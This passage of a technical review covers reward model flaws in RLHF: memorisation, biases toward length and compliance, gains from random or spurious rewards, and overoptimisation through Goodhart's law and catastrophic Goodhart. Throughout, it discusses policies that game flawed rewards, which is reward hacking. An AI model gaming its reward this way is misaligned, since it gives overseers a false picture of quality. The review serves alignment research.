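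On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model wrote each answer. The reward models never received this information, but language models have recognisable styles. The reward models generally favoured the same language models as people did. When a person preferred an answer from a usually unpopular model, reward models trained on that pair had often memorised the exception, while reward models not trained on it tended to pick the wrong answer.

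Verhoeven and colleagues treat the identity of the model that wrote an answer as an artefact of the dataset. A person who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can't prefer it for that reason, and a reward model that relies on the writer's identity may fail on answers from other models. However, the 84 features leave out some real differences in quality, such as accuracy, so omitted-variable bias may inflate the apparent effect of the writer's identity.

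On Community Alignment, where one model wrote every answer, the background of the person judging the answers mattered more. Reward models did worse on pairs judged by people with at most a secondary education, especially when those people were absent from the training data. Their English proficiency and choice of topics did not explain the difference. About nine in ten of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised patterns created by how the data were collected.

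Education overlaps with recruitment wave, so this conclusion is uncertain. People with less education may have had different preferences, which a reward model trained mostly on other people's choices would fail to predict. If so, ignoring the difference would make the reward model worse for them.

### Longer and more compliant answers as a default

Length and complexity mattered more than twice as much for held-out PRISM pairs as for pairs in the training data. The reward models appear to have relied on a rule that longer, more complex answers are better, and memorised some of the exceptions. On new pairs they could apply only the rule, so they did worse when people preferred the shorter answer. The effect of length was much weaker and less consistent on Community Alignment.

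Compliance followed a similar pattern. Reward models readily predicted that people would prefer an answer that did what they asked, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal. Favouring compliance could cause harm when refusing is right. By contrast, the measures of sycophancy had little overall effect. Held-out performance fell when only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question, so these reward models had not simply learned to favour such answers.

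These results depend on features that the researchers chose in advance. To look for others, they adapted a method from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. The input was the difference between the numerical representations of two answers. The autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair. One language model described each feature from examples, and another checked the descriptions.

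On PRISM, reward models ranked some pairs well whether or not they had trained on them, and these pairs tended to have long, neutral, compliant answers. The most memorised pairs often had very short preferred answers, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling results included answers on divisive political subjects, where people may reasonably disagree. These features distinguished the groups less clearly on Community Alignment.

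This supports the earlier results only tentatively. Verhoeven and colleagues had trouble reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues reported, and many of their own features were nearly identical to one another. To get more useful features, they also trained the autoencoder to predict how strongly reward models had memorised each pair, so some of the separation between the groups comes from the method.

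### What the preference data contain

A reward model may favour a feature because people's choices favour it. Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven preference datasets to examine this. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the answers in each pair differ, from the preferences people express by choosing between those answers. If none of the answers in a dataset refuse a request, the dataset contains no evidence about whether people prefer refusals.

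Answers in PRISM often vary in tone and in whether they engage with the question, while those in Community Alignment vary more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. This difference probably explains why compliance mattered so much more to reward models trained on PRISM.

The table gives examples of expressed preferences. It shows how much an answer's chance of winning changed when the answer had each feature, after the researchers controlled for length.

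| Dataset | Feature | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
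| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points |

The sustainability result shows how a reward model could learn a correlate of people's preferences instead of the cause. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request, so people were apparently rejecting irrelevant material. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the people in Community Alignment placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could learn to penalise the subject itself, and then give low scores to good answers when someone asks about sustainability.

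The preference for length also appears in people's choices. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for measuring the traits that feedback encourages, found that people in the PRISM dataset tended to choose the more verbose answer. This doesn't show that they wanted length for its own sake, since people usually chose the shorter answer in Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs.

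The features that Movva and colleagues found predict people's choices fairly well, achieving on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. They also matched 60% of the reasons that people in Community Alignment had written for their choices, compared with 33% for randomly selected features. But the researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because the representations they used are unlikely to capture correctness. Their method could therefore miss one of the main causes of human preference. They also caution that the features may correlate with people's choices without causing them.

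Changing the labels gives more direct evidence that these patterns affect reward models. On LMArena, people often chose an unsafe answer over a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), with no clear loss elsewhere. The original model's low score was therefore partly a result of learning what these users preferred.

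Averages also hide differences between people. In Community Alignment, paragraph answers did much worse overall than bulleted lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of people preferred paragraphs. This is an example of the hidden context described earlier. Memorising one person's exceptions won't help a reward model predict what a new person wants.

### Features inside reward models

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that computes scores from the features of a sparse autoencoder, so that the model itself is easier to inspect. One feature responds to structured material about calculation or programming, and another to ethical subjects such as privacy. Both tend to be active in answers that people prefer. GPT-4o wrote these feature descriptions, which identify what a passage is about more clearly than whether its calculations or ethical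 claims are sound.

*SparseRM* (2025) builds a small reward model on features from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google. For TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the paper links four of the ten most prominent features to judging whether statements are correct. One is described as "WRONG, untrue remarks", and another responds to negation or disagreement. The paper presents this as evidence that Gemma has internal mechanisms for judging correctness. But true answers to such questions often contradict a popular belief, so a feature that detects disagreement could help the reward model pick them out without checking the facts.

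## Training on rewards that leave quality out

Even a biased reward model captures some of what people value, but several groups have trained policies on rewards that capture little or none of it, such as the length of an answer, its overlap with another answer, or a coin toss. Some of these policies still improved. Learned reward models could contribute less than people assume, but there are other possible explanations. The judges might share the reward's bias, the starting model might already have had the ability being tested, it might have seen the test questions in pretraining, or the training algorithm might have effects of its own.

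### How much of the gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from ordinary RLHF came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B reward models and policies on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote one good reply and one deliberately unhelpful one.

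Answers grew longer on all three datasets, most of all on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 tokens (pieces of words) to 230. To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. The gain within bands, which length doesn't explain, made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

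The 2% of WebGPT's reward gain not due to length is a rough estimate, because few answers after training were as short as those before it. Tripling the KL penalty kept the average answer at 120 tokens and raised this share to 15%, but length still accounted for most of the gain. The share may be higher for Stack partly because its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

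Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and trained on length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often simulated judges (OpenAI language models) preferred each policy's answer to the starting model's. Average answer lengths in tokens are in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
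|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward models. With 500 test prompts per dataset, though, the margin of error is around four points either way, so a small advantage for the learned models could have gone unnoticed.

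Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated judges may themselves be biased towards long answers. This bias could explain the whole result on Stack, because picking the longest of eight answers did almost as well as training. It can't be the whole explanation on WebGPT and RLCD, where the judges rated the longest of eight answers no higher than ordinary ones, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the policy trained on length.

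The researchers suggest that the KL penalty explains this result. Padding an answer with repetition would move the policy far from the reference policy. The policy incurs the smallest penalty for writing more when it produces the kind of long answer that the starting model was already likely to give, and those answers tend to be more descriptive. Similarly, in the earlier example, a length reward raised the share of correct answers because correct answers were usually long.

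### Attempts to control for length

Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to the reinforcement learning, including strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards, penalizing length and discarding long answers. Answers were still longer than the starting model's in every case, and some runs failed to raise the reward. But much of the extra length was unnecessary. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges liked these answers about as much as those from ordinary RLHF.

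People's choices favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would match 56% of the labels on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models favoured length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between the reward model's score and length averaged 0.72.

*A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF* removed preference pairs from the training data until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Some of that drop may come from having less data, but it suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but the policy trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting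 model and still beat ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. So a reward model can learn something other than length with suitable data. Balancing hardly helped on RLCD, where the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

The researchers also tried a change similar to Shen and colleagues' contrast training, adding pairs in which the rejected answer was written for a different prompt. This roughly halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT, to 0.35, without lowering the reward model's accuracy on any dataset. Policies trained with this reward model had mixed results against ordinary RLHF, winning 58% of comparisons on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

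Singhal and colleagues also tracked how reward models scored individual pairs of answers during training. On most pairs, the two scores stayed close together, so the models never learned to tell those answers apart. When the models were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, and they did so on most of the pairs they confidently got wrong.

### Word overlap with a reference answer

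Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used a reward that looks almost as crude as length. BLEU is a metric from machine translation that compares an answer with one or more reference answers:

BLEU = brevity penalty × exp(weighted average of log p₁, log p₂, log p₃ and log p₄)

Here p₁ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. The brevity penalty lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference.

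On 889 prompts from LMArena, BLEU agreed with people's choices 74.2% of the time when it had five references written by language models. An 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matched people's choices 65.1% of the time.

The researchers then used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train policies on 5,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

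| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU's formula doesn't measure quality, but the reference answers it compares responses with do reflect quality. The fact that BLEU came close to the learned reward model therefore doesn't show that a reward can leave quality out. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the world's population in 2000, with the answer in both Ukrainian and English. The reference gives 6.1 billion under a heading for each language, so a response with the right number and both languages shares more words with it. When a very small language model wrote the references, BLEU's agreement with people fell to 60.9%, which is worse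 than choosing by length.

Chang and colleagues also had two co-authors compare 120 pairs of answers without knowing which policy produced them. The first judged the BLEU-trained policy's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases. The second did so in 52.5% and preferred the other policy's answer in the remaining 47.5%. In an automatic check of individual claims, the BLEU-trained policy was more factually accurate on two of three question sets and equally accurate on the third.

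Training with BLEU had one side effect that can't have come from the reward. Afterward, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%, although fewer than 1% of the references began that way. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency left over from pretraining. The same idea is central to the debate about random rewards.

### Random and incorrect rewards in mathematics

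In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Each reward was a rule that scored an answer 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 points |
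| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | A most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | Any answer, half the time | 21.4 points |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. The effect also depended on the test. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

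Incorrect rewards contain some information, because many wrong answers are close to the right one and come from mostly sound reasoning. The random reward contains none, because its average is the same for every answer. The optimal policy under the formula given earlier is then the reference policy, and without a KL penalty, every policy is equally good. Any improvement must therefore come from the starting model, the prompts or the algorithm.

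### Abilities the model already had

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. The model was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 95%.

To test whether code was a cause of the improvement, researchers made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, which helps explain why the model families respond differently.

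Code explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the reward for incorrect answers raised MATH-500 scores as much as before. They suggest that training also reduced unwanted behaviors such as repetition.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found that the untrained model did much worse when its prompts used the official chat template, a fixed conversation layout that the model had not learned. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to the level it reached without the template.

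### Test questions seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues argue that the main cause was contamination of Qwen's pretraining data with test questions and their solutions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problem exactly.

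They then generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, rewarding answers at random produced small, unstable changes, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

This is strong evidence that MATH-500 results overstate how much random rewards can improve a model. It is weaker evidence that memorised answers explain all of the improvement, because the new problems differ in other ways. Their answers are long decimals instead of the short answers typical of competitions, and the model may not have had a better strategy for training to amplify.

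*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination explanation with newer models. Training with incorrect rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at completing truncated test questions, so this seems to have brought out memorised text. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B and absent in Llama and OLMo.

Later results show gains that memorised answers can't explain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training on newly generated school arithmetic. The table shows the average gain after 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

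| Saved version of OLMo-2-7B | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of mid-training | large gain | 26.8 points |

Mid-training is a later stage with selected, more task-focused data. The model may have met many similar problems there, but not these ones.

The gains from random rewards were erratic. At the start of mid-training, four of eight runs raised accuracy from 13.5% to between 59% and 78%, while the other four contributed little to the average gain. Across twelve saved versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. Mao and colleagues often report the best run, but identifying it requires knowing the correct answers, so the averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards achieve.

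### Effects of the training algorithm

GRPO "clips" an update once a token's probability has moved more than about 20% from its value when the policy generated the answer. With random rewards, increases and decreases in a token's probability would cancel out on average without clipping, but Shao and colleagues show mathematically that clipping introduces a bias.

Wu and colleagues give an example of how this favours what the model already tends to write. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so the bias can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and gets no consistent push. The model's strong habits therefore get stronger, which helps if they are good ones.

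When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs improved by chance. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they give clipping as the main explanation for the gains and state that large gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Clipping could still matter, because a small bias can build up over many steps while the larger, random part of the signal tends to cancel. But the conflicting runs suggest that clipping isn't necessary for a gain.

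Chen and colleagues also dispute that the effect is limited to contaminated Qwen models. When they used random rewards to train a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out contamination.

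Their explanation is that strong models lose less when rewards are random. An answer's advantage determines how strongly training favours it. If c of G answers to a prompt are correct, random rewards reduce the correct answers' total advantage by an average of c(G − c)/G. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is exactly the total advantage that correct rewards would have given those answers, so random rewards always remove the whole benefit on average. The formula helps explain why strong models' results fluctuate less, but not what makes them improve.

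Two of Mao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the gains depend on the starting model. In one, they trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. The version from mid-training gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which version had written the answers, and the version from the end of pretraining gained 0.6 or 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were the same for both versions, they can't explain the difference.

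In the other experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions and coin-toss rewards, so training must have made it use something it already had. The researchers acknowledge that this could be something as superficial as a more reliable way of producing answers.

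Random rewards don't always improve a model. In Chang and colleagues' control experiment, training on random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model's instruction-following and made the smaller model's worse. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and others in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement in reasoning and sometimes reduced it.

### Programmed rewards and learned reward models

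Shao and colleagues wrote their rewards as rules and knew from the start that the random one ignored correctness. Their experiments measure how a policy reacts to such a reward. Shao and colleagues didn't test learned reward models, although Verhoeven and colleagues cite their paper, alongside Shen and colleagues' tests, as evidence that reward models miss causes of human preference.

The random-reward results do matter for experiments that judge a reward model by the policy it produces. If a policy can improve by 20 points when rewarded at random, its improvement under a learned reward model is weak evidence that the reward model gives higher scores to better answers. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing any new reward with random and format rewards, and on several families of models. Such a control was useful in Chang and colleagues' study, where the random reward did so little that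 most of the gain from BLEU must have come from what BLEU measured.

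## How a flawed reward affects the policy as optimisation continues

A policy trained on a flawed reward can improve at first, but if training continues for long enough, its true quality often starts to fall while the learned score keeps rising. This overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

Using human judges to measure how quality rises and then falls would take a huge number of comparisons, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in their place.

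### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward

The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each small model, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

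They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. With the reference policy's average score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

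The coefficient a reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b reflects how quickly the gains fade. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The second formula can't hold very close to zero because its slope is infinite there.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gold reward of a²/(4b). The gain disappears at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1. The gain disappears at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

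For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Suppose u is the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of that answer by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n for them, the result is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-16, the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The table uses the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

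| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the possible gain here, and even a very large n does limited damage. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000.

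Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data raised the gold reward substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference to it.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Plotting gold reward against the learned score instead made the two methods' curves look much more alike.

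"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports reinforcement learning experiments run mostly without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty raised the learned reward model's score at a given KL divergence but didn't change the score from the gold reward model, which stood in for human preferences. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early, though the paper cautions that this result may depend on the training settings.

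### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model isn't enough to make quality fall. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. On average, each extra point of learned score then brings this much true reward:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the policy's true quality rises by half a point for each point of reward it gains, so the policy never gets worse. Similarly, in the earlier example of a reward for length, the share of correct answers on the usual prompts levelled off but did not fall.

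Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout that range but not beyond it. The researchers compare this to a reward that fails to depend on relevant features. A policy loses nothing by ignoring such a feature while the feature increases with the score, but it can lose a lot when raising the score reduces the feature.

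The gold reward is itself a reward model of the same general kind as the ones under test, so it may share some of their errors. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want, which could cause further overoptimisation.

### What later experiments changed

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but didn't stop quality from declining, and may have made the decline worse. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),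 overoptimisation can start before the policy has gone through its training data once.

The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this result covers only two sizes, and cites conflicting evidence. In one study of direct preference methods, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In other settings, more capable agents often got higher learned rewards but lower true ones.

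Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

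σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

KL divergence and the data both limit the gain. For any positive t, a standard inequality caps the gain at K/t + tσ²/2, where K is the KL divergence. The lowest value of this cap is σ√(2K), which explains why gold reward first rises with the square root of K. The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and a policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows only as √(2 log N).

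More preference data therefore has strongly diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. The theory also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow roughly with log M.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer with the larger reward models. The pattern also held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

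These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, whereas real reward models learn features that apply to new answers. The theory therefore can't show what happens when a reward model learns the wrong features.

### Rewards that omit something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that leave out a feature people value. In its model, a state of the world has several attributes, and people always want more of each. The attributes can't all increase indefinitely because resources are limited. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

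"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that, in its model, if a robot optimising a proxy reward settles on a final state, every attribute that people value but the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one in the proxy. That would raise the proxy reward, so the robot wouldn't have finished optimising.

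One example is a recommendation system with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only advertising revenue and engagement quality, because the others are harder to measure.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16, and that none can fall below zero. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement, the two rewarded attributes, first raises the total to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Continuing until diversity and well-being reach zero raises revenue and engagement to 7.1 each, but the total falls to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

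Minimising an omitted attribute does not always cause severe harm, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility eventually falls below any chosen level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing any attribute far enough leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and the second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

RLHF meets these conditions only partly. Some qualities of an answer compete: a short answer can't cover every detail, and one that only reassures the user can't deliver necessary criticism. But a correct answer needn't be shorter or less polite than a wrong one, so the policy may not have to give up correctness to score well. Reward models also seldom ignore a valued feature completely, and developers normally stop training well before the learned score reaches its maximum. The theorem therefore describes a risk of prolonged optimisation better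 than it predicts the result of an ordinary training run.

Updating the reward can help in this model. If the robot wastes no resources, small optimisation steps on a proxy will improve true utility when the proxy consists of the attributes that currently add the most utility relative to the resources they use. People can then revise the proxy before further optimisation lowers true utility.

Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their curve. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model each time, the final gold reward is higher by b × d × log k than with a single round. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances from each round can be summed. The estimate may be optimistic, since collecting new comparisons didn't fix the policies in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments.

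### Small average errors and large losses

A reward that omits nothing important can also lead to a bad policy, because its average error can be low even when its error on a rare answer is large. Training may then make that answer common. Lamparth and colleagues cite Fluri and others among the researchers who have analysed versions of this gap between the answers used for testing and those a policy learns to write. They add that the gap can hide the fact that a repair has only moved a bias to another feature.

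The formula for the optimal policy shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the reference policy produces one bad answer in 1,000. The bad answer has a true reward of 0 and all others have 1. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives the bad answer 10, so its average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.01. The optimal policy then produces the bad answer 89% of the time if beta (the weight of the KL penalty) is 1, and 8% of the time if beta is 2.

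More generally, an answer that the reference policy writes with a small probability q takes over half of the output when its score exceeds the others by about

β × log(1/q)

For a one-in-a-million answer with beta at 0.2, a lead of 2.8 points is enough. An error of that size adds only a few millionths of a point to the average error. So for a fixed beta, no nonzero average error, however small, guarantees a good policy.

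Reward models plausibly make errors like this, because their training data covers a tiny fraction of possible answers. But a policy may never find these errors. Reinforcement learning updates the policy using answers the policy has sampled, so it could easily miss an isolated one-in-a-million answer. The danger is greater when the score rises steadily as the policy moves towards the error, as it did for the robot arm that learned to spin faster and faster.

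*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way for a small error to cause a large loss. An agent can stay at an intermediate goal or continue to a final goal worth a large reward M. After reaching the final goal, it spends a very long time in an ordinary state that earns little. If the learned reward wrongly gives M/20 for each step at the intermediate goal, the agent earns more per step by staying there than by pursuing the final goal. This problem mainly affects agents that work through long tasks. In ordinary chat training, each answer gets one score, so a policy can't keep collecting rewards at an intermediate step.

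### Extreme scores and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy from shifting towards rare answers with inflated scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty can do this depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. The paper treats the learned reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that P(X > x) × e^(tx) grows without limit for every positive t.

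They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof gives extreme scores slightly more probability. Suppose a policy exceeds a very high score t with probability 1/t. This adds about one point or more to the average reward, at a KL cost of roughly

(1/t) × log((1/t) / P(score > t))

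If the original probability is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, the KL divergence is 0.014 nats when t is 1,000 and 0.00003 when t is a million. The policy can therefore gain a point of reward with almost no KL divergence. If the probability is e^(−t), which is light-tailed, the KL divergence stays close to 1 nat however large t is.

A policy this close to the reference policy almost always writes ordinary answers. If true quality is light-tailed, the policy's average quality is about the same as the reference policy's, even though its average reward is very high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on how it proceeds.

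If errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality provably grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked approximately normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence.

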